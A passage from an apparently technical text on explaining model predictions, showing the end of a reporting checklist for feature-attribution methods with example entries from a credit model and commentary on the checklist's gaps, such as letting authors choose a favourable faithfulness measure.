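| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | Completeness, symmetry, dummy and others |
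| 7 | Number of samples or steps, random seeds and approximation error | No sampling error |
| 8 | Whether the scores change when the model is randomised | They do |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | An error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of random noise |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Income and the ratio of debt to income correlate at 0.71 |

Items 1 to 5 would immediately expose the baseline mismatch in the x1 · x2 example and take only a few lines to report. Item 9 is weaker because it asks for only one measure of faithfulness. These measures rank methods differently, so authors can pick the most favourable one. Even the credit example omits the stability measure. The checklist also has no item for what the user wants to find out, although the choice of method depends on this according to both Han's and Bilodeau's results.
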